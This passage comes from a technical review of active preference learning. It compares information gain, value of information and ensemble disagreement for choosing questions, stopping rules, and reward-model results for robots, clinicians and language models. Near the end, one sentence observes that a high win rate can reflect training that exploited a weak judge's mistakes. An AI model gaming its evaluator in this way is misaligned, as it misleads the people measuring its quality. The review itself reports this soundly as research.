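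These tests show that a score that uses information about the new setting can beat one that doesn't. They measure agreement between rewards, not regret, so we don't know how much the robot's behavior would improve.

### One effect across many patients

*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, October 2026) has a more specific target, which is to find out which of two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease is better for a group of similar patients. The treatments affect 13 symptoms in different ways, so comparing them requires knowing how clinicians weigh one symptom against another. The system shows a clinician two sets of symptoms, and the clinician chooses the preferable one.

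The target is the probability Ψ that, for patients of a given kind, the outcome of the first treatment would be preferable to that of the second. If Ψ is above 0.5, the first treatment is the better choice. A query's score is the information its answer gives about Ψ, averaged over the kinds of patient who need a decision.

An example in the paper shows how this differs from learning preferences in general. For half of the outcomes, the treatment improves both mobility and pain. For the other half, it improves mobility but makes pain worse by the same amount. The system has no information yet about how much either symptom matters, or even in which direction. A question about pain alone would give information about the clinician's preferences and help predict their judgement in either half. But any answer raises the estimate for one half and lowers it for the other by the same amount, so the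 question gives no information about Ψ.

An exact calculation would be slow, because Ψ is an average over many pairs of outcomes and depends on the preferences in a complicated way. Giordani and colleagues approximate it with a straight line around the current best estimate. Pairs of outcomes that are hard to rank then get the most weight. The score for one kind of patient becomes

h(Φ(m / √(λ² + v))) − E_z[h(Φ((m + τz) / √(λ² + v − τ²)))]

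Here m and v are the mean and variance of the reward gap between the two options, λ is the noise in the answers, z is a standard normal variable, and h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. The number τ is the covariance between the reward gap and Ψ, divided by the standard deviation of Ψ. If τ is zero, the two terms are equal and the question's score is zero, no matter how uncertain its answer is. The system can compute the average over z quickly from a few dozen points.

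The tests used 2,000 artificial patients based on a real cohort and a simulated clinician. Giordani and colleagues compared their method with BALD, the standard form of information gain, and with *expected predictive information gain*, which targets the clinician's answers to individual comparisons between the two treatments' outcomes. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 questions, multiplied by 1,000:

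| Difference between treatments | Random | BALD | Predictive information gain | Information about Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the treatments differed strongly, regret after 80 questions was 0.003 with the new method, 0.024 with predictive information gain and 0.053 with BALD. The three methods tied when the treatments hardly differed. The new method's advantage over predictive information gain also shrank with more questions. With a mild difference between treatments, the error after 150 questions was 0.3 with the new method and 0.4 with predictive information gain, but still 1.7 with BALD.

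Yet in the mild case, all three methods predicted the clinician's answers to new comparisons almost equally well, with accuracies about 0.01 apart after 80 questions. This is unusually direct evidence that two systems can estimate a person's preferences equally well overall and still differ in how well they estimate the preferences that a decision depends on.

The target is still a proxy for the decision, because choosing a treatment requires knowing only whether Ψ is above or below 0.5, while the score also rises with information about whether it is 0.8 or 0.95. Giordani and colleagues also warn that targeting an average may make the learned preferences less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients. The simulated clinician answered with the kind of noise the model assumed, whereas real clinicians disagree with one another.

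### Looking ahead to other questions

The exoskeleton method in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* aims at a set of unresolved comparisons instead of one decision. Each query compares a new setting with the last one tried. The method, *boundary lookahead*, first collects a target set Z of 32 settings whose comparison with the last one would be informative. It then computes

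U(Z) = average over the settings in Z of the information that comparing each with the last one would give

score(s) = U(Z) now − expected U(Z) after trying setting s

A query scores highly if its answer would leave little to learn from the other comparisons. Plain information gain measures what a query reveals about the reward anywhere, including regions that affect none of the comparisons in Z. A query can also score highly by improving the system's predictions of how the wearer's body will respond.

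The query counts reported earlier for a 10% prediction error, 413 for boundary lookahead and 563 for information gain, come from 30 simulated users who cared about eight outcomes. Information gain needed fewer queries than random questions when users cared about few outcomes, but more when they cared about the largest number tested. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage throughout. It took 1.15 seconds to choose each query, compared with 0.78 for information gain, but this difference matters little when a trial takes two minutes.

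Its largest relative gains were on comparisons between settings with similar rewards. For comparisons with a reward gap of at least 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, about 50 queries were enough to reach the same 10% error. Mistakes about near-ties matter least, because either setting will do almost as well. This may explain why boundary lookahead only matched information gain at choosing from one fixed range of settings, but did better under new restrictions. A restriction can rule out the clear winner, and the system then has to choose among settings it did not need to rank before.

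## Can information gain tell a system when to stop asking?

A score that ranks questions always puts one of them first, even when none is worth the user's time. Researchers often avoid the problem by fixing the number of questions in advance. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed a stopping rule instead. Their system gives each query Q a cost c(Q) and looks for the query with the highest

IG(Q) − c(Q)

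The system stops if information gain minus cost is negative for every query. The cost can stand for the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard it is to tell what a question is about. Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that the system should stop if and only if this stopping condition holds, assuming the aim is to collect as much information as possible after subtracting the costs.

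### The theorem and its simulations

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some query has a positive difference, asking it and then stopping beats stopping now. The other half must show that when no single query pays for itself, no series of queries does either:

1. The information from a series is the gain from the first answer, plus the gain from the second answer given the first, and so on.
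2. Each later gain is at most what the same query would supply if the system asked it now, because earlier answers may already have revealed part of it.
3. No query has a better difference now than the best one, Q*. A series of n queries therefore nets at most n × [IG(Q*) − c(Q*)], which is negative.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule in the four simulated environments they had used to compare information gain with volume removal. Their main cost function favoured pairs of clips that differ mostly in one feature, since people may find these easier to interpret:

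c(Q) = ε − d₁ + d₂

Here d₁ is the largest difference between the two clips on any feature, d₂ is the second largest, and ε is a constant. To set ε, the paper simulated 100 users and found when each user's learned weights stopped improving, defined as the point where their similarity to the true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row. It then averaged the values of ε that would have made the rule stop at those points and used the average for 100 new users. In all four environments, the rule stopped with close to the highest total of information minus cost. A constant cost, c(Q) = ε, gave similar results.

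This shows that a stopping point tuned on some simulated users also suits others with the same range of preferences, but not that ε reflects how much of a burden a question is to a person. The tuning needed the true weights, which a designer doesn't have for real users, and the measure of success was the same difference that the rule uses. The cost function also mixes units. Because the researchers scaled every feature to the same variance, a feature difference of one standard deviation cancels out one bit. Two clips that differ by two standard deviations in one feature and not at all in the others get a discount of 2, which is more bits than any answer could supply, even with "About Equal" as a third option.

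### Bits and minutes

Subtracting the time a person spends answering a question from the question's information gain requires a rate for converting seconds to bits. A designer who subtracts 0.1 bits for a question that takes 15 seconds to answer has decided that a bit is worth 150 seconds of the person's time, whatever the bit is about.

Suppose the dish-carrying robot uses the rule with a threshold of 0.3 bits per question. The stove question supplies 1 bit, so the robot asks it, although the answer is worthless because its route never passes the stove. The speed question would be useful, but it supplies only 0.278 bits, so the robot stops without asking it, and its expected payoff is still 0.5. The robot would still stop there if the right speed were a thousand times as valuable. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, it would ask both questions, but no threshold would make it ask only about speed.

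Value of information also needs an exchange rate, between reward and minutes, but an owner can have an opinion about this one. The rate is how much time they would give up to have their dishes carried at the right speed.

Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, had to choose an exchange rate when they built an information-gain baseline to compare with their own method, COIL. Their robot puts away a known sequence of objects. For each one, it can act alone (at a cost of 10), ask where the object should go (20), hand the task to the human (80), or ask for a demonstration (50, 100 or 200, depending on the user). A mistake costs 100. The baseline takes the action with the highest value of

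gain − κ × cost

Gain is the fall in entropy for a question about preferences and the rise in the predicted chance of success for a demonstration, so with cost included, the formula compares three different quantities. Vats and colleagues tried six values of the scale factor κ, from 0.001 to 1, and kept 0.01 because it gave the lowest total cost. At that value, one unit of gain offsets 100 units of cost. They note that if κ is too high, the baseline picks the lowest-cost option regardless of information gain.

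COIL measures everything in costs, so it needs no such factor. It plans the rest of the session under each possible answer, and asks about a preference only if the expected cost of the new plan, plus 20 for the question, is no higher than the cost of the current plan. This rule weighs the value of information against the cost of asking. If an object appears only once, the lowest-cost plan may be to leave it to the human, who already knows where it goes, in which case the robot has no use for the answer.

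The table shows the results for sessions of 15 objects in a simulated grid world:

| Cost of a demonstration | Preference questions: baseline | Preference questions: COIL | Total cost: baseline | Total cost: COIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 631 | 631 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 974 | 840 |
| 200 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 1,310 | 1,158 |

The baseline asked the same number of preference questions regardless of the cost of acting on the answers. In a simulated packing task with 30 objects, the baseline asked for a demonstration of every object when a demonstration cost 50 or 100, and of none when it cost 200. Some of COIL's advantage may come from planning the whole session, whereas the baseline picks one action at a time. COIL also must be given the upcoming objects in advance.

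### Gain per unit of cost

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) divides each action's expected gain by its cost instead of subtracting the cost, and takes the action with the highest ratio at each step. It searches for a design that balances several conflicting objectives, and splits a fixed budget between testing designs and asking a decision-maker questions. A test costs 5 units and a comparison between two outcomes costs 1. An *indifference adjustment*, which asks how much one objective would have to change to make two outcomes equally good, costs 1.15. The extra 15% comes from a study of 83 roofing professionals, who needed about that much more time and effort for adjustments than for comparisons.

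Division works for choosing between the two kinds of question because both gains are in bits, so the exchange rate cancels. An adjustment is the better choice if it provides more than 1.15 times as much information as a comparison.

For a test, however, the gain is an expected improvement in utility. Burnat acknowledges that this differs from a fall in entropy, but argues that the ratios of gain to cost are comparable because both gains are proxies for lower regret. Yet the choice between a test and a comparison can depend on the units of the objectives. Suppose a test has an expected improvement of 0.5, or 0.1 per unit of cost, and a comparison has an expected gain of 0.2 bits, or 0.2 per unit of cost. QUIVER asks for the comparison. If the designer now records every objective in units a tenth of the size, and adjusts the choice model to match, the test's expected improvement becomes 5,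 or 1 per unit of cost. QUIVER then runs the test instead, even though the designs and the person's preferences are the same.

With simulated decision-makers, all methods had almost no regret on two easy problems. QUIVER had the lowest regret on two harder ones, at 2.14 versus 2.24 for the best reported alternative on the first and 2.82 versus 3.77 on the second. The second lead is uncertain because each average comes from five runs and QUIVER's had a standard deviation of 1.4.

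Ranking actions by a ratio also cannot determine when a system should stop, since some action always ranks highest. QUIVER continues until it has used up its budget of 500 units.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

Even if a designer finds the right exchange rate, the stopping theorem has a gap. Step 2 of the proof is true on average over the earlier answers, so it holds for a list of queries fixed in advance. But a particular answer can make a query more informative than it was before, and a system that chooses its next query after receiving that answer can exploit this.

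Suppose one owner in four uses only mugs (group 1) and the others use only glasses (group 2). Each owner wants their own kind on either the upper or the lower shelf, with equal probability, and doesn't care where the other kind goes. The robot has three questions:

- The group question reveals whether the owner uses mugs or glasses. Its information gain is the entropy of a 25–75 split, 0.811 bits.
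- The mug question asks which shelf is better for mugs. Mug users answer reliably and glass users answer at random, so the gain is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 bits.
- The glass question asks the same about glasses. Only the mug users answer at random, so the gain is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 bits.

Each question costs 0.85 bits:

| Plan | Information (bits) | Cost (bits) | Net (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
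| Group question only | 0.811 | 0.85 | −0.039 |
| Glass question only | 0.750 | 0.85 | −0.100 |
| Mug question only | 0.250 | 0.85 | −0.600 |
| Group question, then always the glass question | 1.561 | 1.70 | −0.139 |
| Group question, then the question that matches the answer | 1.811 | 1.70 | 0.111 |

No single question gains more information than it costs, so the rule stops immediately. But asking about the group and then asking the matching question would gain 0.111 bits after subtracting the cost of both questions. The rule stops too early in this way at any cost between 0.811 and 0.906 bits per question.

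After the group question, the glass question supplies 1 bit if the owner uses glasses and nothing otherwise. Its average is still 0.75 bits, which is why the fixed list in the fifth row does worse. The adaptive plan gets 1 bit from its second question in either case, which violates the proof's assumption that no later question can supply more than 0.811 bits.

By its own measure, the rule never stops too late but can stop too early. The simulations suggest that stopping too early rarely mattered in the four environments, since the stopping points were close to the highest totals that greedy selection reached. In the shelf example, the total under greedy selection would fall to −0.039 after one question and then rise to 0.111, so frequent failures of this kind would have produced peaks after the stopping points. However, the simulations could not reveal better plans that begin with a question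 greedy selection would not choose.

### The guarantee that Bıyık and colleagues dropped

The property that step 2 needs is adaptive submodularity, the form of diminishing returns behind volume removal's guarantee. A function of a set is *submodular* if adding an item to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. The information from a fixed list of queries has this property if the answers are independent once the weights are fixed. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, define the stronger version for plans that respond to answers:

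Δ(Q | answers so far) ≥ Δ(Q | answers so far and any further answers)

Here Δ is the expected benefit of asking Q next. The inequality must hold for every possible set of further answers, not just on average. Information gain violates it in the shelf example, because the answer "glasses" raises the gain of the glass question from 0.75 bits to 1 bit.

Golovin and Krause prove that any score with this property has the same 63% guarantee as volume removal, provided its expected benefits are never negative. They also construct "treasure hunting" problems that lack the property, in which the answers to some queries together encode where the valuable query is. Under standard assumptions about computation, no fast algorithm comes close to the best plan on all such problems.

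In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed the same guarantee for information gain. Their proof relied on a 1978 theorem about ordinary submodular functions, which covers fixed lists but not adaptive plans. They dropped the guarantee from the journal version, printed in 2022, explaining that information gain is "only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". But they kept the stopping theorem with the same proof, which cites the submodularity of mutual information in step 2. The objection that led them to drop the guarantee therefore applies equally to the stopping theorem.

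In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) study groups of people with different rewards who rank options without saying which group they belong to. They warn that greedy selection by information gain may not come within any constant factor of the best plan. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but they use information gain because volume removal performs far worse in practice.

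Weaker guarantees exist. If people make no mistakes and the goal is to identify the weights exactly, greedily choosing either/or questions by information gain is equivalent to halving the version space. Golovin and colleagues report that this needs at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions on average as the best plan, where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate. With 100 equally likely candidates, the factor is 5.6. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) covers scores that are only partly adaptive submodular. It uses a number γ to measure how close they come, and guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − exp(−γ) of the best plan's result, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. These results limit how much worse greedy selection can be than the best plan, but they do not show that a system should stop when no single query is worth asking.

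### What a system can safely rule out

The square-root bound gives information gain a more modest role. It says that a query's value of information is at most S × √(I/2), where S is the span of the rewards and I is the information gain in nats. If a question costs C, measured in the same units as the reward, asking it alone cannot pay when

I < 2(C/S)²

| Cost of the question, as a share of the span | A single question cannot pay if it supplies less than |
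|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0003 bits |
| 5% | 0.007 bits |
| 10% | 0.029 bits |
| 30% | 0.26 bits |

The test is safe for a single question because it can only reject. It would discard many near-identical pairs without planning, but the stove question would pass at every cost in the table. The test also does not assess questions that are useful only in combination with another.

A robot can stop asking questions once U, the reward it expects to lose by not knowing its owner's preferences, is below the smallest penalty for asking a question. No number of answers can raise the expected reward by more than U, so no series of questions would then be worth asking. The entropy of the remaining candidates gives an upper bound on U, but this bound is usually too loose to replace U in the test.

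Estimating U from 100 sampled weight vectors takes 101 planning calls, one for each vector and one for their average. Scoring a pool of 500,000 pairs by value of information takes about a million. In the example where a medium speed always earns 0.85, a robot that looks one question ahead stops however small the penalty for asking, although U is 0.15. If each question carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot can safely stop because the penalty exceeds U. A penalty of 0.01 is below U, so the test does not justify stopping, and the robot is right to continue because four answers would add 0.1 to the expected reward for a total penalty of 0.04.

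## Which objective works with neural reward models and language models?

All the scores so far need a sample of possible rewards from the posterior. That is manageable when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. But few people could list the features of a good summary or a natural-looking walk. Designers of such systems often use a neural network that works out the reward from the raw text or movement. Even a small network has thousands of parameters, and a language model has billions, so exact sampling from the posterior is impractical. Designers approximate it instead, usually in one of these ways:

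- An *ensemble* is a handful of networks with different random starting points. Each trained network counts as one sample.
- *Dropout* switches off a random selection of units in a single network. Repeating a prediction with different units switched off gives a range of results, which serve as samples.
- A *subspace* method lets the parameters vary only along a limited number of directions and keeps a normal distribution over them.

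Any error in approximating the posterior carries over to the score. Suppose half of the true posterior picks option A with a probability of 95% and the other half with a probability of 5%, so the question's true information gain is 0.71 bits. Even five perfect samples from this posterior would have a 1 in 16 chance of all coming from the same half, and the computed information gain would then be zero. This error would be more common with networks that resemble each other.

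### How disagreement relates to the other scores

*Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of the networks' predictions about an answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, call it the most common score based on uncertainty. If network m gives answer A a probability of pₘ, and p̄ is the average over all M networks, then

disagreement = (1/M) Σₘ (pₘ − p̄)² = p̄(1 − p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(1 − pₘ)

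Information gain has the same form, with the entropy h(p) in place of p(1 − p):

information gain = h(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ h(pₘ)

In each formula, the second term subtracts the person's own inconsistency. Without that term, disagreement would be half the volume removal score. By Pinsker's inequality, information gain in nats is at least twice the disagreement. The two are almost proportional when every prediction is near 50%, but information gain gives more weight to differences between predictions near 0% or 100%.

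Another version counts votes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* takes the fraction p of networks that favour A and uses p(1 − p), which ignores how confident each network is. The table compares the scores for four pairs of clips, where half of the networks give A the first probability and half give it the second:

| Predictions for A | Votes, p(1 − p) | Variance of probabilities | Forecast entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
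|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0003 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.029 |
| 1% and 19% | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.469 | 0.078 |
| 5% and 95% | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 1 | 0.714 |

Counting votes has the same weakness as volume removal, because a question to which every network assigns probabilities near 50% can score as high as one that sharply divides the networks. The variance of the probabilities avoids this problem, but it still ranks the second pair above the third, whereas information gain ranks the third above the second.

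### Simulated robots and games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used ensemble disagreement to choose pairs of short clips from simulated robots and Atari games. They called it a crude approximation and found that it worsened performance in some tasks. They wrote that the system would ideally use the expected value of information, but left that to future work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, wrote that the ensemble method had helped in around three quarters of the tasks.

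*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested two scores, disagreement and information gain, with two approximations of the posterior. It describes both scores as estimates of the value of information. The system picked clips from existing recordings, learned a reward from simulated answers, and used the same recordings to train a policy for that reward. In the table, 100 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the performance of a random policy. Each number is an average of three runs.

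| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |
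| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 71.9 | 69.4 |

Replacing the ensemble with dropout lowers the average by 26 points for disagreement and 33 for information gain. Changing the score but not the approximation shifts the average by at most 5 points, and information gain's lead with ensembles comes entirely from the kitchen task. The paper recommends ensemble disagreement, saying that it beat random questions on all five tasks, but its table shows that random questions did better in merging traffic. The advantage of ensembles also depended on the algorithm used to train the policy. With a different one, dropout did better, and the result for ensemble disagreement in the small maze fell from 93.5 to 54.8.

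More accurate reward models did not always produce better policies. In merging traffic, reward models trained with any of the four active methods predicted unseen comparisons better than those trained on random questions (86–89% correct against 84%), yet random questions led to the best policy. In the medium maze, dropout with disagreement raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, but the policy's performance fell from 71.6 to 52.6.

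A pilot study with six people found no benefit from active selection. For the average person, policies scored 119.8 with random questions, 117.3 with ensemble disagreement and 116.8 with ensemble information gain, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. The system chose each person's 15 questions from a pool of only 100, which limited how much any selection method could help.

Zhou and Biyik made a similar comparison with a better approximation. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on eight answers and records how its parameters change. It keeps the 200 main directions of change and starts with a normal distribution over them. After each new answer, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. It can then sample 100 networks without training each one.

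They compared it with four other approximations on 12 simulated control tasks. Each session had 60 questions, from a pool of 150,000 pairs, and 5–15% of the simulated answers were wrong. The measure of success was how much probability the learned reward gave to unseen answers, on a logarithmic scale, over the whole session. The table shows differences in a normalised version of this measure:

| Approximation | Information gain minus random questions | p-value | PreferenceEKF's lead when both use information gain |
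|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace (normal distribution around one trained network) | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Sampling the last layer only | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 0.01 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most, while PreferenceEKF's gain was small and not significant. Judging by the figures, PreferenceEKF with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with information gain. In these tasks, therefore, using a better learning method improved results more than choosing better questions.

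The choice of objective still mattered. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or forecast entropy, PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did no better than with random questions. They rank information gain first overall, disagreement second and entropy third. With real answers from a crowd, however, active selection did not help any of the five approximations. They suspect the crowd's preferences were too varied for a single reward to capture.

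The policies trained on the learned rewards all performed about equally well, despite the differences in accuracy. The benchmarks may be partly responsible, because an algorithm that learns from recordings of good behaviour can do well by copying that behaviour. In one running task in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a policy trained with a reward of zero everywhere scored 3,898, compared with 4,096 for the true reward, so a task like this reveals little about which questions were better.

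### Is the score or the uncertainty estimate at fault?

Gleave and Irving investigated why active selection failed for a language reward model. They started from a language model with 417 million parameters and used people's recorded choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For each question, the system drew 16 pairs at random and chose one. They tested three scores for making this choice: the least confident prediction, the variance across an ensemble, and *Thompson sampling*, which picks one network at random and takes the pair that this network rates highest. After 4,096 answers, none of the three had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

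This could mean that the scores were poor, that the uncertainty estimates were poor, or that all the pairs were about equally informative. To test the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the true answer probabilities. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was only 0.25 with three networks and at best 0.36 with 42. They concluded that poor uncertainty estimates were largely the cause, probably because every network started as a copy of the same pre-trained model, with only the final layer different.

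The test does not rule out the other explanations. Even an exact posterior would not give a correlation of 1, because variance predicts the typical size of an error rather than the error on a particular pair. The answers were also noisy or hard to predict, since a model of this size trained on all the data agreed with people only 62% of the time.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) tested active selection by measuring how the trained language model behaved. In all three, AI models supplied the answers.

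| Study | Score | Random baseline | Labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Variance of predicted choice | Random pair from the same 16 responses | Under 20,000 to match 200,000 collected offline | Win rate of trained model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Several, with the same uncertainty model | Random pair from 30 models' responses | About 60,000 in the main test | Reward model and trained model, separately |
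| Oh and colleagues | Variety of responses, then reward gap | Random pair from the current model's responses | Drawn from sets of 10,000 examples | Win rate and general ability of trained model |

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the problem of similar networks by attaching 100 small networks to one shared language model and giving each its own fixed random component, which helps keep their predictions different. For one prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair of responses with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer and so are comparable to two identical clips.

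Only part of the tenfold saving in labels comes from the choice of questions. The offline baseline asked only about responses from the original model, whereas the new system kept training the model and asked about its latest responses. A fairer comparison is with a version that also trained continuously but asked about random pairs. Selecting pairs by variance beat that version too, but the paper shows the difference only as a curve. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation. The simulator that answered the questions also evaluated the final model, so the result does not show how much real people would prefer it.

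### When a good question is a bad training example

Melikidze and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the choice of score matters. They kept the uncertainty model the same and changed only the rule for picking pairs. They evaluated each resulting dataset by training a reward model on it and, separately, by using it for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preferred and rejected responses. The table shows the improvement over the starting model. They treat differences of at least 0.008 for the DPO-trained model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant.

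| Rule | Pair it selects | Trained language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible quality gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |
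| DeltaQwen | One large and one small model's response, with no label | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax measures the width of the confidence interval for the winner, so it is closer to disagreement than to true information gain. It did about as well as random selection for the reward model but significantly worse for the language model. The two rules designed to find large quality gaps did much better than random selection on both measures, except that double reverse Thompson sampling was only modestly better for the reward model. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

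The results for DeltaQwen suggest why. It always labels the large model's response as preferred without asking anyone, so it gains no information about preferences, yet it produced the best language model. DPO learns from the two responses themselves as well as from the choice between them, so a pair with an obvious winner can be a good training example even if asking which response is better would reveal little. However, DeltaQwen's data produced a poor reward model, and its advantage largely disappeared under two other training methods.

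*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives the opposite advice. It favours near ties, on the grounds that ambiguous pairs are the most informative, and proves a bound on the number of labels needed to learn a reward model. The advice makes sense for that purpose. Once the system has a fairly good estimate, with β at 1, the information gain of a pair is roughly

p(1 − p) · g / 2 nats

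where p is the predicted probability of one answer and g is the variance of the reward gap. For a given g, this is highest when p is 50%, but g is close to zero for two nearly identical responses. A useful near tie is a pair that the system expects to be close but could be wrong about.

Large gaps did not help in every DPO experiment. Oh and colleagues first selected the prompts to which the model gave the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the model's probabilities. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and found no consistent gain in win rate over random pairs. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. One possible reason their result differs from Melikidze and colleagues' is that all the candidates came from one model, so they may have varied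 less in quality than responses from 30 models.

Neither step of this method estimates uncertainty about the judge's preferences, so its failure is not evidence against information gain. The method did appear to protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 12.4 points with random pairs but only 0.4 with active selection. The random runs had a standard deviation of 14.1 because some collapsed and others did not. That judge was relatively weak, and models could win more than 90% of its comparisons while losing over 10 points of general ability. A high win rate can therefore mean that training has exploited the judge's mistakes.

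### Fewer unknowns, or a score tied to behaviour

One way to avoid a posterior over a whole network is to learn most of the network from other people first. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a short list of numbers, z, which the reward and the policy both take as an input. For a new user, only z is unknown. The system looks for the set of questions whose answers would give the most information about z, so it favours questions on which earlier users disagreed. Because the posterior over z is normal, the system can calculate the information gain exactly if it assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely, which is a simplification because some answers are usually easy to predict.

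None of the three 2026 language-model studies calculated the value of information, which Christiano and colleagues had called the ideal. When a model is in training, the value of an answer depends on how it changes the next version of the model, so an exact calculation would need a separate training run for each possible answer to each candidate question. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* didn't need these runs for its car because the car's networks had already learned how good each action was under many different preferences.

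A chatbot that writes 16 drafts and shows the user the best one is choosing from a similarly small set. The drafts form 120 possible pairs, so with 100 sampled rewards, computing the expected utility of the best option (EUBO) for every pair takes only 12,000 comparisons of two numbers. But the pairs with the highest EUBO could be poor training data for DPO. Double Thompson sampling, which like EUBO tends to pair responses that are both likely to be good, produced a worse language model than random selection did.
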